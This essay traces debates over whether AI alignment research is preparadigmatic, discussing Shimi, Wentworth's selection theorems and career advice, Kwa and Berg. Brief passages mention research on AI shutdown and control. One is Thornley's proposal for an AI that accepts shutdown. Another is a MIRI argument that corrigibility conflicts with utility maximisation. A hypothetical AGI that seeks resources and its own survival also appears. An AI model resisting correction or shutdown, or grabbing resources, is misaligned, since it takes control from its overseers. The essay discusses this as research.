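Shimi treated Goodhart's law in a similar way. According to the law, if people optimize hard for a measure of what they want, the measure stops tracking what they want. Critics object that human values keep changing, so there is no fixed target for the measure to miss. Shimi borrowed the idea that if an easy problem is impossible, any harder version is impossible too, just as someone who can't run five kilometres can't run a marathon. If a moving target is harder to hit than a fixed one, the law applies to changing values as well. He admitted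 that people dispute whether a moving target is harder to hit, but thought that this was the right thing to argue about.

These analyses make the arguments easier to criticise but don't test them. Turner's theorem may be correct and still have little bearing on the systems companies train.

### The method applied to selection theorems

On 18 October, Shimi published "Epistemic Strategies of Selection Theorems", in which he applied the method, as an example, to John Wentworth's proposal to prove selection theorems. These are results about what kind of agent a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. Shimi compared a piece of research to a computer program that outputs knowledge, and wanted to write out the program's algorithm.

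He first separated selection *mechanisms*, such as natural selection, from selection *criteria*, which specify what survives but not how. Coherence theorems use a criterion, showing that an agent that never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Applying such a theorem to a real AI system requires explaining what would expose the system to those bets and penalise it for accepting them. A theorem is also easier to prove if the agent must cope with many kinds of environment, but it then applies to fewer real cases.

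Existing theorems constrained only an agent's behaviour. Wentworth wanted theorems about internal structure, for example that an agent must contain a separate model of the world. Shimi expected these to hold only for most of the agents that a mechanism selects, since selection might always turn up an odd exception. For each step of such an argument, he listed ways to break it:

| Step in the argument | How a critic could break it |
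|---|---|
| Agents with the structure are easier for selection to find | Show that selection easily finds many agents without it |
| Most selected agents have the structure | Show that they are not a majority, or that the author counted the wrong set of agents |
| A proposed way of sampling agents usually yields the structure | Show that real selection finds different agents |
| The mechanism in the theorem matches the real one | Show that the real one differs in ways that change what it selects |

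Shimi thought a structural theorem would partly make up for researchers' inability to experiment, because they would know something about how the technology works before anyone had built it. One commenter called this possibly the best one-sentence summary of the theorems' use, and added that many of the objections in Shimi's list could be tested empirically.

A reader from another school could use the list to criticise Wentworth's work without first accepting his view of agency. This is a practical answer to the problem with schools that Shimi had described at the start of the year. But the list doesn't help with the last step, which is working out what a theorem's conclusion means for a real system once the theorem applies to it. Shimi thought most applications of theorems went wrong here. He had seen people do this step and had done it himself, but he could not describe how, and he left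 it as an open problem.

### Disagreement and the missing object

Shimi's 2021 essays give two different reasons for thinking that alignment was in an unusual state. Early in the year he pointed to its schools of thought, and in October he pointed out that the technology it studied did not exist. Only the first is on Kuhn's list of signs that a field is preparadigmatic. Optics before Newton and early research on electricity were both preparadigmatic, although researchers could observe light and experiment with glass rods. Sociologists can also observe their subject, but Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, called sociology a field full of hidden premises. Sociologists who rely on random surveys, for instance, assume that what they study does not depend on the fine structure of social networks.

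A field can have a paradigm before the object it studies exists. A commenter on the October essay objected that modern engineers do not design bridges by tinkering, but use mathematics and materials science to work out whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it. Shimi replied that this strategy needs the science to be in place already, and that people built bridges by trial and error for thousands of years before it was. His reply is sound, but it makes the problem a missing theory rather than a missing object. Engineers can manage without the finished bridge because they share a reliable theory of bridges. Alignment lacked such a theory, which brings the argument back to Kuhn.

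The same commenter wanted to use formal methods, in which programmers write a mathematical specification and prove that the code meets it. Shimi thought these methods were far too slow and weak for advanced AI, and that writing the specification would be as hard as proving that P is not equal to NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in complexity theory. The difficulty of writing a specification is also a separate complaint from the one about the missing technology, because people can agree on a specification for a system that hasn't been built.

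The missing object could still have kept the schools from agreeing. Franklin's theory won support by explaining a jar that any electrician could charge and discharge. No school of alignment can win over the others that way if nobody can try a proposal on the kind of system it is meant for. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued in August 2022 that researchers might not agree on which agendas could work because alignment does not follow the standard scientific method. A former cosmologist who commented on Shimi's essay had seen something similar in the study of the universe's first moments, on which nobody can experiment. The commenter remembered colleagues relying on personal intuition and disagreeing spectacularly about how to apply probability to possible histories of the universe. But cosmologists share a great deal of physics, so they could disagree about this and still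 have a paradigm.

A commenter on Shimi's *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation* (2024) argued that Kuhn's account was less relevant to alignment because there had until then been no artificial agents to study, and so no tools for developing testable theories of agency or alignment. Researchers did have fairly capable AI models, and the commenter thought Kuhn's account suited interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, better than it suited alignment as a whole. The commenter expected the idea of a preparadigmatic science to become more useful as researchers learned to measure properties such as agency and misalignment.

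### Shimi's later view of Kuhn

Shimi made the study of epistemic strategies his main work. He spent two months training for it, which he wrote up in *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist* (2022), and then worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, where he also ran the incubator Refine. *Methodological Therapy*, by Shimi, Teixeira and Clothiaux, describes a three-person epistemology team that focused on helping established researchers before turning to newcomers.

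In 2021 Shimi accepted Kuhn's picture of science but argued that alignment needed something different. In July 2022 he rejected that picture for much of science too. In *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?*, posted as "Levels of Pluralism", he wrote that parallel lines of research were far more common in science than "Kuhn's naive paradigmatism" allowed, and that physics was an unrepresentative case. He took one example from the historian Hasok Chang. Nineteenth-century chemists could measure the weights in which substances combine, but they needed atomic weights to work out a formula such as H2O, and they needed the formula to work out the atomic weights. They pursued several systems side by side and reached agreement by the 1860s.

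If mature sciences often work like this, the existence of schools is poor evidence that alignment was immature, and Shimi's own argument from early 2021 is much weaker. But the chemists, unlike Kuhn's early schools of optics, shared the measurements that every system had to fit. Shimi also set a limit on pluralism. He thought researchers should seldom replace the original problem with a variety of *problems*, because they would drift towards the easier ones, and in alignment they had to solve the hard one.

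He repeated the criticism that August in *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy* (2022), complaining that Kuhn "pretty much defines a mature science as having only a single paradigm". A reader later replied that Kuhn had allowed for an earlier period in which several paradigms compete, and that alignment was in that period. Citing the chatbot Gemini, the reader added that Kuhn also allowed sub-paradigms to coexist within a dominant paradigm if they did not oppose its rules. That would account for some of the variety Shimi had found in mature sciences, though perhaps not the chemists' rival systems of atomic weights and formulas.

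By 2024 Shimi was recommending Chang's history of the thermometer as a guide to how a science begins. The first people to measure temperature needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, to compare their instruments. Without a thermometer they could not check that these points were fixed, and the temperature of boiling water turned out to vary. They used rough devices anyway and corrected their initial assumptions as they learned more.

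## John Wentworth's selection theorems and career guide, 2021

John Wentworth published *Selection Theorems* (2021), a proposal for a research programme on what agents are, on 28 September 2021. Shimi analysed it three weeks later. Wentworth had quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant for alignment research a year later. The post does not contain the word "preparadigmatic", but he used it that November in a career guide. In the guide he told newcomers to bring their own research programme, whereas he had offered them a shared one in *Selection Theorems*.

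### The type signature of an agent

Wentworth began by asking what kind of thing a goal is. Theorists usually describe a goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, but they disagree about what counts as an outcome. In coherence theorems it is the result of a bet, while AI researchers often use whole states or histories of the world. Human goals seemed to Wentworth to be about variables in a person's own model of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, rather than either of these.

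He called this a question about type signatures. In programming, a function's type signature specifies what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. An agent's type signature, in Wentworth's sense, answers three questions:

- **Representation:** What are the agent's high-level parts, and what data structure describes them?
- **Interfaces:** What passes between those parts, and between the agent and its surroundings?
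- **Embedding:** How do the abstract parts correspond to the neurons, circuits or other physical stuff that the agent consists of?

In these terms, a selection theorem identifies which type signatures evolution, training or market competition will favour in a broad class of environments. It usually assumes part of the signature and derives the rest. Coherence theorems, for example, assume that the agent deals with its environment only through bets whose possible outcomes are fixed in advance. They derive a representation made up of one utility function and one probability distribution. The inputs are observations, which update the probabilities, and the output is the action with the highest expected utility. The theorems constrain the embedding only weakly, because they only require the agent to behave *as if* it had these parts. A long list of instructions that produced the same choices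 would qualify.

The clearest example of selection is the Kelly criterion, a result about repeated betting. Suppose gamblers can repeatedly stake any share *f* of their wealth on an even-money bet that they win 60% of the time. The logarithm of their wealth then grows on average by 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*) per bet. This is highest when *f* is one fifth, and wealth then grows by about 2% per bet. A gambler maximizing expected wealth would stake everything each time and eventually lose it all. The theorem predicts that after enough bets, the richest gamblers will be those who bet as if they cared about the logarithm of their wealth, though it gives them no reason to care about it.

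Both results concern behaviour. Wentworth also had one about internal structure, which he called the Gooder Regulator theorem. It assumes that a system has a separate component that carries information from its observations to its later choices, and that selection favours good results and a small component. The best such component is then equivalent to a probability distribution over the states of the world, given what the system has observed. The theorem derives the contents of this world model but assumes that the system has a separate component to hold it.

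### The agent that would not trade

Wentworth's clearest example of two theorems that give different answers comes from an earlier post, *Why Subagents?*, in which an agent chooses pizza toppings. The agent will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. It prefers either to plain pizza, and both together to either one alone.

The usual argument for a utility function starts from cyclic preferences. An agent that would pay a cent to swap A for B, another to swap B for C and a third to swap C for A ends up with A again, three cents poorer. The pizza agent has no cyclic preferences, so it can't lose money this way, but assigning a number to each pizza still can't describe what it prefers. If pepperoni had the higher number, the agent would give up mushroom for it, and the reverse would hold if mushroom did. If the numbers were equal, the agent would be indifferent and swap either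 way for free.

One can still rank the pizzas by arbitrarily putting pepperoni above or below mushroom. Wentworth called the result a weak utility function and thought it misdescribed the agent. It implies that the agent has a preference the observer hasn't learned yet, when the agent may really prefer to keep whichever pizza it has.

His alternative was a committee of two that must agree unanimously to any change. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

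| Pizza | Utility to the pepperoni member | Utility to the mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap only if neither number falls. It will move from plain to anything else and from one topping to both, but it will never exchange one topping for the other. It pursues what economists call a Pareto optimal outcome, in which no available change would help one party without hurting another. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The number of members it needs is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two here and is always finite if the number of options is finite.

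Wentworth argued that gaps like the one in the pizza example arise whenever an agent has internal state that its choices can change. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if New York is split into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". Neither state can turn directly into the other, so the traveller never chooses between them and has no preference between them. A financial market also has internal state, which is the distribution of wealth among its traders, who will not spontaneously give their money to one another. Two markets with identical prices can therefore make different trades, and a market does not generally have a single utility function.

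Both theorems can be correct, since one assumes the agent has no internal state and the other allows it. But they define a goal differently. In the coherence theorems, a goal is one number for each outcome, so it fixes an exchange rate between any two things the agent wants. In the subagents argument, it is a list of numbers with no exchange rate between them, and what the agent will accept depends on what it already has. Someone who tried to learn the pizza agent's values by assuming a single utility function would see it refuse both swaps, conclude that it valued the toppings equally, and predict that one extra cent would persuade it to switch. The committee would refuse the cent unless the losing member cared about money more than about the topping.

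A reader objected that people who say the mind contains subagents mean something more substantial than a gap in its preferences. Wentworth answered that the absence of cycles is already a strong constraint. He compared it to the rule that moving an electron between two points in a static electric field takes the same energy by every route, a rule most conceivable fields would break. He also conjectured that evolution would find it easier to build real subagents than something that merely acted like them, because any rearrangement of real subagents would still avoid waste. His argument left out uncertainty, so the version with probabilities, which is the one that matters for real agents, remained a conjecture. Even the claim about markets lacked a general written proof. A commenter and a colleague searched the economics literature and found only a result for a restricted kind of utility function.

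The committee might also waste opportunities without going in circles. Suppose it expects two offers. One would help the pepperoni member a lot and slightly hurt the mushroom member, and the other would do the reverse. The committee turns down both, although accepting both would leave each member better off. Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that agents with gaps in their preferences do play strictly dominated strategies, which some alternative is sure to beat. If so, selection would tend to close the gaps and produce agents with a single utility function. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offered theorems to show that they were wrong. The dispute mattered in practice because Elliott Thornley had proposed using such gaps to build an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button.

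Petersen thanked both Thornley and Wentworth for comments on his drafts. The three disagreed about the answer but accepted the same test, whether an agent plays a dominated strategy, and they expected a proof to settle it. Kuhn's early schools of optics had no comparable agreement. By 2023, at least this part of agent foundations had shared problems and standards, whether or not alignment as a whole did.

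### A programme that others could join

Wentworth wanted many people to work on selection theorems, and most of *Selection Theorems* explains how they could. They could apply an existing theorem to a real system, see where it failed and repair it. He had arrived at subagents this way, by trying to apply coherence theorems to financial markets. They could also strengthen a theorem, combine two of them, or check one on a real system. Someone who wanted to start from scratch could take a fact from biology, such as that animals fixed to one spot do not usually develop brains, and ask whether it holds for agents in general. He thought that newcomers would need little preparation and could work in parallel without duplicating one another's work. He expected the results to merge eventually into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", or perhaps one.

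This was quite close to Kuhn's normal science. The programme had model results to copy, a family of similar puzzles and a rough standard for a good answer, but it lacked an achievement that had already impressed people outside it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his newsletter, thought the work would be more useful than some other alignment research he had seen proposed, but he was more excited about studying particular ways in which people might develop advanced AI. He also asked how the theorems would lead to a solution. Wentworth replied that researchers who wanted to align AI with human values did not know what kind of thing they were aligning it with, and that those who wanted to find a dangerous agent inside a trained network did not know what kind of thing to look for.

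Another commenter doubted that there was one right answer. They might want to model people's beliefs as plain statements for one purpose and as probabilities for another, and they saw no reason not to. Wentworth thought the system being modelled limited the choice. If a forecast has two separate peaks, for example, a single best estimate with a margin of error will mislead readers, however convenient the format. The commenter still expected engineers to choose a format based on what they needed from it. The lack of agreed frames matters less if different frames suit different purposes, because researchers can then use several without being confused. But if agents have a definite type signature, most of the frames in use are probably wrong.

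### "Preparadigmicity"

On 19 November 2021 Wentworth published *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and recommended his job to people with strong technical backgrounds. The guide links to the post on selection theorems, and it has a section headed "Preparadigmicity", which argues as follows:

1. People lack answers about alignment and agency, but they also "don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems".
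2. The existing frames are almost certainly not enough, so the field needs people who will invent new ones.
3. Independent researchers are well placed to do this because they are not committed to the strategy of an organisation or a senior researcher.
4. Since the field has no shared frames, these researchers must put a lot of effort into explaining their own frames, tools and strategy.

Wentworth supported the premise about missing frames in three ways. He said that alignment was largely a problem that had not happened yet, about technology that nobody had invented. He quoted Kuhn's passage on optics before Newton, in which every writer had to build the field anew, and said that it "very much applies to alignment research". When he invited readers to suggest further reading in the comments, he warned that this might start a big debate over what was good for beginners, which would at least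 show how much everybody disagreed, and added, "I did warn you that the field is preparadigmatic!"

The joke is the weakest of the three, since teachers in settled fields also argue about reading lists. The quotation from Kuhn describes a preparadigmatic field, so it helps only if alignment fits that description, and Wentworth did not go through any examples to show that it does. The problem does lie in the future, but engineers plan for many future problems with theories they already share. To support the claim that existing approaches fail, he referred readers to a talk and to MIRI's rocket dialogue, and noted that lots of people disagreed with both.

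The need for new frames is an incomplete argument for independent researchers, because freedom from other people's agendas does not make anyone original. Wentworth partly addressed this gap. He quoted Shimi's observation that most people who set out in a direction nobody has tried end up in the obvious direction that everybody has tried. He recommended using combinations of knowledge that others in the field lacked, as he had done with systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He warned that an idea that needed only programming and some machine learning had probably occurred to someone already.

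Wentworth based the advice about explaining partly on the field's needs, since discussing frames was "a necessary step to spreading ideas and eventually creating a paradigm", and partly on the researcher's need to get paid. In his summary of one manager's view, the Long-Term Future Fund usually needed a clear application, a reference from someone it trusted, or public writing that showed an understanding of the problem. A newcomer was most likely to succeed with public writing. Wentworth told readers to write up their strategy and the intuitions behind it, with plenty of examples, for people with totally different frames. This is sound advice about grants whether or not alignment is preparadigmatic, because a small fund with no fixed research agenda has to work out what each applicant is doing.

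In the same guide, Wentworth asked applicants to identify the most important problems in the field and say how they would solve them. He took these questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask them of chemists over lunch at Bell Labs. Wentworth could not assume, as Hamming could with chemists, that people in the field would broadly recognise one another's lists. He guessed that the grantmakers cared less about whether an applicant agreed with them on the field's disputes than about whether the research had a plausible path to being useful.

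A few weeks later, in *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth wrote that "we're mostly just fundamentally confused about agency and alignment" and that nearly all the available gains would come from becoming less confused. MIRI had made essentially the same case for deconfusion. Wentworth also predicted that within five years alignment would move from a "basically-preparadigmatic state", in which researchers did not know what questions to ask, to one with a general roadmap and set of tools.

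Wentworth wanted a paradigm that explained how agents work. The 2022 series "Paradigm-building" argued that this would not be enough, because alignment researchers also have to bring about a particular future and need a plan for doing so. Wentworth compared the plan to getting from the airport to the car-rental desk on a holiday in Australia, which travellers have to do but don't need to work out before they book their flights. He argued that if all the hard parts of alignment are about understanding reality, research can be only about that. He did not defend that premise, which the other schools would have disputed.

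### Kwa's objection

In early September 2023 the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa wrote that people might be badly misunderstanding the claim that alignment is preparadigmatic, and gave Wentworth's guide as an example. Kwa drew on Kuhn, who says that a paradigm gains its status by being better than its competitors at solving a few problems that researchers in the field have come to see as acute. Schools with different approaches therefore need to agree on some of the problems, though not on how to think about them.

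On this reading, Wentworth had the wrong remedy. Researchers arrive at a paradigm when someone produces a result that impresses people in other schools and shows that part of that person's frame was right, not by explaining their frames to one another until everyone settles on "some weighted average of the frames". Kwa advised researchers to talk to other schools mainly to learn which problems those schools considered important, and then to work on those problems using their own frames. As a test, Kwa suggested five people who each represented a cluster of alignment researchers: Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau. The only reply to the comment was "Strong agree". Kwa later added that researchers must first develop their frames far enough to solve something.

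Kwa was right about Kuhn, in whose account Franklin won over the electricians by explaining the Leyden jar. Wentworth quoted Kuhn on how a preparadigmatic field behaves and then recommended that behaviour, but he left out the later part of the account, in which one school wins. His own work could have offered a better way to establish a paradigm. A correct selection theorem that showed interpretability researchers where to look inside a network would have won more support for his frame than further posts explaining it.

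But Wentworth had called explanation a necessary step, not a sufficient one, and Kwa's remedy also needs some explanation. Any electrician could see that a Leyden jar gave a shock, but a machine-learning researcher can't see that a theorem about committees solves anything until someone explains what the committee stands for. Kwa's advice also works only if the five clusters have acute problems in common, and Kwa did not name one. If there are none, a researcher who follows the advice can impress only one school at a time, which is roughly what Kuhn thought the early optical writers did.

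### What became of the theorems

The fullest later review of *Selection Theorems* called the programme the most promising "agent foundations flavoured research paradigm". The reviewer compared it to a computer science result about sorting. A program that sorts a list by comparing items two at a time must distinguish between all the orders the list could be in. Five items have 120 possible orders, and six yes-or-no comparisons can separate only 64, so some lists need at least seven. The number of comparisons needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as *n* log *n*, on any hardware and with any comparison-based method. The reviewer hoped for similar safety guarantees, which would hold however engineers built their AI and become more reliable as systems grew.

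The reviewer's example of such a result was an argument by people at MIRI that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let humans correct it, tends to conflict with maximising expected utility. The reviewer presented this as an impossibility result derived from coherence theorems, but added in a footnote that Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, had told them it was more of a "research intuition".

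The reviewer admired the programme but also doubted its central concept, the agent. Coherence theorems assume preferences that are complete, never change and do not depend on the path taken, which is untrue of people and of markets. Wentworth had said much the same. The reviewer went further and questioned whether the AI systems that end up mattering will be agents at all. A base language model, trained to predict text, is powerful without obviously having goals. The reviewer wanted to replace "agent" with "artifact", meaning anything that an optimising process produces, from a brain to a sorting program.

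Another reader agreed that the post was valuable because it had taught them that any argument from coherence should eventually turn into an argument about selection. But they had seen little research on selection theorems in the couple of years since, and wondered whether the programme was too hard for the field at that stage. One researcher suggested that a conference paper they had co-written counted as a selection theorem, though their group had done the work independently. The paper was about how learning algorithms behave when rewards depend on both their actions and the probabilities of those actions. The reviewers praised the post's framing and its advice to newcomers, but none of them pointed to a new theorem that another school of alignment had taken up.

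### From convergence to a postmortem

Wentworth remained optimistic for another year. In *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), he reported that alignment was on schedule to acquire a paradigm and that he could tentatively see its general shape. He, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had all arrived at roughly the same theoretical problem of how an AI's internal concepts correspond to things in the world. Interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it through experiments. He gave a 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one or two years.

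The evidence for convergence was partly private. When a reader could not find the shared problem in Garrabrant's recent posts, Wentworth said Garrabrant had not published much on it and the two had discussed it in person. He also admitted that many interpretability researchers had not yet absorbed his framing of the problem. He treated agreement on a problem as the hallmark of an early paradigm, whereas Kuhn, and later Kwa, looked for agreement on a solution. His own attempt to compute natural abstractions, the concepts he expected any capable mind to find useful, basically failed in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, though a more limited attempt in an image-generating network went quite well.

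*The Field of AI Alignment* (late December 2024), subtitled "A Postmortem, and What To Do About It", opens with the story of a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth wrote that much of his optimism had rested on the field moving "from pre-paradigmatic to paradigmatic" and that this hope was "basically dead". He conceded that some paradigm had formed, but around easy problems instead of those likely to decide whether humanity survived.

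Wentworth explained this with a selection argument. Two graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that humans rely on. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on having AIs debate each other and produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Nobody can easily measure whether Bob's work reduces the danger, but everyone can see that he is making progress on something. When this happens across the field, most of the researchers who remain are like Bob. Wentworth added that researchers often flinch from a hard problem within seconds of noticing it and justify it afterwards.

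Kuhn would have found part of this unremarkable, since normal scientists also choose puzzles they can expect to solve. Wentworth's complaint in 2024 was that alignment researchers cannot choose problems that way, because their field exists to prevent a disaster. Shimi had made the same point in 2022. Wentworth now said the field was getting the wrong paradigm, whereas in the 2021 career guide he had said it had none.

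Wentworth did not argue that the popular problems were the wrong ones, which he said would take hundreds of pages. He linked to earlier posts instead and apologised to the researchers he was criticising. One reviewer therefore thought the post did more harm than good. They said Wentworth was wrong about verifiable facts, such as the technical background of scholars in MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, and that much of what he called streetlighting was sensible work on tractable problems. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had cited as an exception, called blanket dismissals silly and defended research on debate. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought people could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the big problem.

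Wentworth blamed recruitment through student groups and wanted people with about the skills of a physics postdoc, mainly for the range of mathematical tools they could draw on. He also wanted them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. The career guide had said that researchers had to explain themselves to people with totally different frames for a paradigm to emerge, but he now expected a better one to grow only if its founders kept some distance from everyone else. A commenter thought he was looking for the wrong people, because preparadigmatic work mainly takes a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did before special relativity. Another replied that such examples leave out everyone who was just as obsessed and found nothing.

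Days after the postmortem, Wentworth said that the chance of a good outcome was definitely below 50% and that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. In late 2023 and early 2024, they had spent three or four months trying to turn their theory into an image editor that would let users change natural features of a picture. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure. A working editor would have been the kind of result Kwa had asked for, one that people could judge without first accepting the theory.

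*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025), from the end of that year, explains natural abstraction with a box of gas. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their positions and speeds until an observer can base predictions only on the gas's total energy, volume and number of molecules. A human and a superintelligence would have to use this same summary, however different their minds were. Natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell's main result from 2023 and 2024, are conditions under which a summary captures everything that distant parts of a system reveal about one another. Wentworth thought it reasonable to call them the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and he called the search for the next one "wide open". One reader objected that he was leaping from a few examples to a general theory, the mistake for which Francis Bacon criticised Aristotle's followers, and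 recommended studying many particular words and concepts first.

*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short LessWrong post, recounts a conversation in which its author asked Wentworth whether natural abstraction was a good paradigm. He said no, but that it was likely to lead to a paradigm closer to the right one. Asked how many paradigms away the right one was, he guessed "maybe 3".

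## Arguments from the history of science, 2022

Cameron Berg (2022) tried to supply a paradigm in *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research*, ten weeks after Wentworth wrote in his career guide that the field lacked one. Berg was studying cognitive science at Yale when he published the first of nine LessWrong posts on 31 January 2022. He took the word "preparadigmatic" from Wentworth and its definition from the American Psychological Association.

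Berg divided scientific work into three stages: deciding what phenomenon to understand, finding the right questions about it, and answering them, often with new instruments such as the microscope. He thought researchers in a preparadigmatic field were still in one of the first two stages. He wanted to complete both for research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and leave the answers to others. Eighteenth-century electricians, by contrast, got their shared questions from a successful answer, Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar. Berg had no such success to support his questions, and argued instead that research that neglected them would probably fail.

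### Berg's five questions

In the second post, *Paradigm-building from first principles*, Berg derived the field's goal from effective altruism because effective altruist funders paid for much of the research. He summed up effective altruism as making things as good as possible for as long as possible. AGI might do enormous good by that standard, but it might also end humanity's future and all the good still to come. Berg concluded that safety researchers should aim to minimise existential risks from AGI. He added that effective altruists also needed to study how to bring about the best outcomes, and guessed that they were giving about 90% of their attention to avoiding the worst outcomes and 10% to achieving the best.

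He then asked what researchers would have to know to reach the goal:

1. What learning architecture will AGI use?
2. What bad outcomes is that architecture most likely to produce?
3. What forms of control would make those outcomes less likely?
4. How can people get those controls put into practice?
5. When will AGI arrive?

Each of the first four questions builds on the answer to the one before, and the date of AGI determines how quickly researchers must answer them all. Berg wanted a plan as well as a theory, so his list then covers the incentives of the people who will own the system.

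The plan also had to cover the values of the people building AGI. Berg imagined that OpenAI, DeepMind and the US Department of Defense each built an AGI that fully shared its maker's goals. The three systems would almost certainly not be aligned with one another, and the military one might start wars to keep the United States dominant. He therefore argued that there was a "human alignment problem" of changing what the builders want, as well as a technical one.

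Berg suggested that researchers open each technical paper with their own answers to the five questions. In his made-up example, a researcher expects AGI in about 20 years, worries that it will seek resources and its own survival whatever its goals are, and hopes to control it partly by training it to imitate people. Shimi had asked authors for similar statements a year earlier. Berg also wanted to poll the field on the same questions to find out which answers nobody was working on. He later joined AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, where he worked on surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists.

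### Did anyone have to answer them?

Wentworth replied under the third post, *Paradigm-building*, that researchers did not need to answer any of the five questions. Thermodynamics sets limits on heat engines of every design, and he hoped for an equally general theory of agents. Work on one architecture would probably go out of date, because a new one seemed to take over about every five years. He thought that listing likely failures and blocking each one might even be harmful, since the fatal failures would be the ones nobody had listed. He preferred to work out what people want from an AI and look for a strategy that achieves it systematically. Timelines made almost no difference to his approach, because he would take the shortest path to aligned AI however much time was left.

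Berg answered with an analogy to dog training. Some methods work on every breed, but Afghan hounds are apparently much harder to train than golden retrievers and need something extra. Two kinds of AGI might likewise both seek power but need different remedies. Wentworth replied that this shows only that architecture *might* matter, whereas Berg had claimed that researchers must understand it. Berg then said he had meant "probably necessary". He also called the claim "basically tautological", because anyone who wants to stop AGI from doing harm has to think about AGI, the harm, the means of stopping it and the deadline. When Berg asked for a complete research agenda that ignored his questions, Wentworth rejected the test because he thought nobody understood the problem well enough to write one, and that anyone who offered one was probably ignoring the hard parts.

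Berg's two defences conflict. If the questions are tautological, every school can accept them, but they don't guide research. If words like "architecture" and "control" have enough content to guide research, they favour the schools that expect to control a particular kind of machine. A commenter, Tekhne, made this complaint, asking how Berg knew that a good strategy would look like control. Another commenter worried that researchers who followed the order strictly would overlook problems common to many architectures. Berg agreed and said there was plenty of useful work outside the sequence.

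Another commenter was comfortable with the questions and instead criticized Wentworth, who they thought was assuming that alignment needed a scientific revolution that would make every current paradigm obsolete. In the commenter's view, that assumption was itself the belief of one school. The commenter belonged to another, which preferred to combine paradigms from existing disciplines.

The thread is better evidence for the label than anything Berg cited. He had tried to write questions general enough for everybody, but the person whose description of the field he relied on thought some of them might do harm. The series also shows one of Kuhn's signs of a preparadigmatic field, because Berg felt he had to start from the purpose of altruism before discussing research. But he was writing partly for newcomers, and introductions in settled fields often start from the beginning too.

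Wentworth did not object to looking for a paradigm deliberately. He praised Berg for seeing that a paradigm's questions must be necessary, since otherwise they would not carry over from one person's work to another's. He thought most people who tried to invent paradigms got stuck before that point. He advised collecting very different approaches, looking for questions crucial to all of them, and then trying to invent an approach that avoided those questions. Berg replied that he had already talked to many researchers with different approaches and that the list came out of those conversations.

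### Whose paradigm?

The most sweeping criticism of the series was a comment on *Paradigm-building from first principles*. The commenter was an alignment researcher but not an effective altruist, and read a good deal of work from outside the movement. They had seen the whole field called preparadigmatic almost exclusively on the three forums and in courses and research agendas that effective altruists had written. They suspected that the claim had more to do with effective altruism than with alignment.

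The commenter suggested several motives for calling the field preparadigmatic. Some funders had said they wanted to support preparadigmatic research, which gave their grantees a reason never to leave that stage. A movement without a paradigm could put off making policy proposals that might divide its members or upset wealthy donors. And a researcher who rejected every existing framework had an excuse not to read other people's work. The commenter also thought that forum readers gave huge numbers of votes to posts about lacking a paradigm and few to posts that chose one and used it to design a safety mechanism.

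These motives are not evidence against the label, which could be both convenient and true. The commenter gave no vote totals, and Berg's own series is a counterexample, with 28 and 29 karma for its first two posts and 5 for its conclusion. The point about funding is more worrying because it requires no bad faith. If funders pay for new frames, researchers will keep proposing them whether or not the old ones have failed. The commenter also remembered less talk of this kind on the forum a few years earlier, but allowed that the memory might be unreliable. It is consistent with the small number of written uses from before 2021.

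Another reader classed interpretability and research on biased datasets as paradigmatic, and MIRI's agent foundations and Christiano's proposals as preparadigmatic. The commenter replied by quoting Kuhn's two senses of "paradigm" from Wikipedia. They agreed that the first two were paradigmatic because the "tribe" of machine-learning researchers supported both, though a few years earlier work on biased data could have ended a career in machine learning. But they said agent foundations and Christiano's proposals were also paradigmatic, within the tribe of effective altruists and rationalists.

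The commenter used "paradigm" in the broad sense of whatever a community shares. Kuhn adopted a similar view of the early schools in 1969. This usage is compatible with calling the field as a whole preparadigmatic, because four research programmes with separate backers do not form a single framework.

Berg and Wentworth were also mostly using the broad sense. Berg's definition requires consensus about the subject and how to approach it, and Wentworth complains in his guide that the field lacks shared frames. The broad sense makes it easier to believe that a paradigm can be built on purpose, since people can sometimes reach a consensus by talking, though they can't produce a model achievement that way.

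### Alchemists and alignment researchers

A philosopher of science defended the label with much closer attention to Kuhn in a seminar paper and a short essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both were probably by Eleni Angelou, a doctoral student at the City University of New York. Angelou's CV (2023) includes a reading group on *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* at the University of Athens. The paper cites work from November 2022, so it was finished that month or later.

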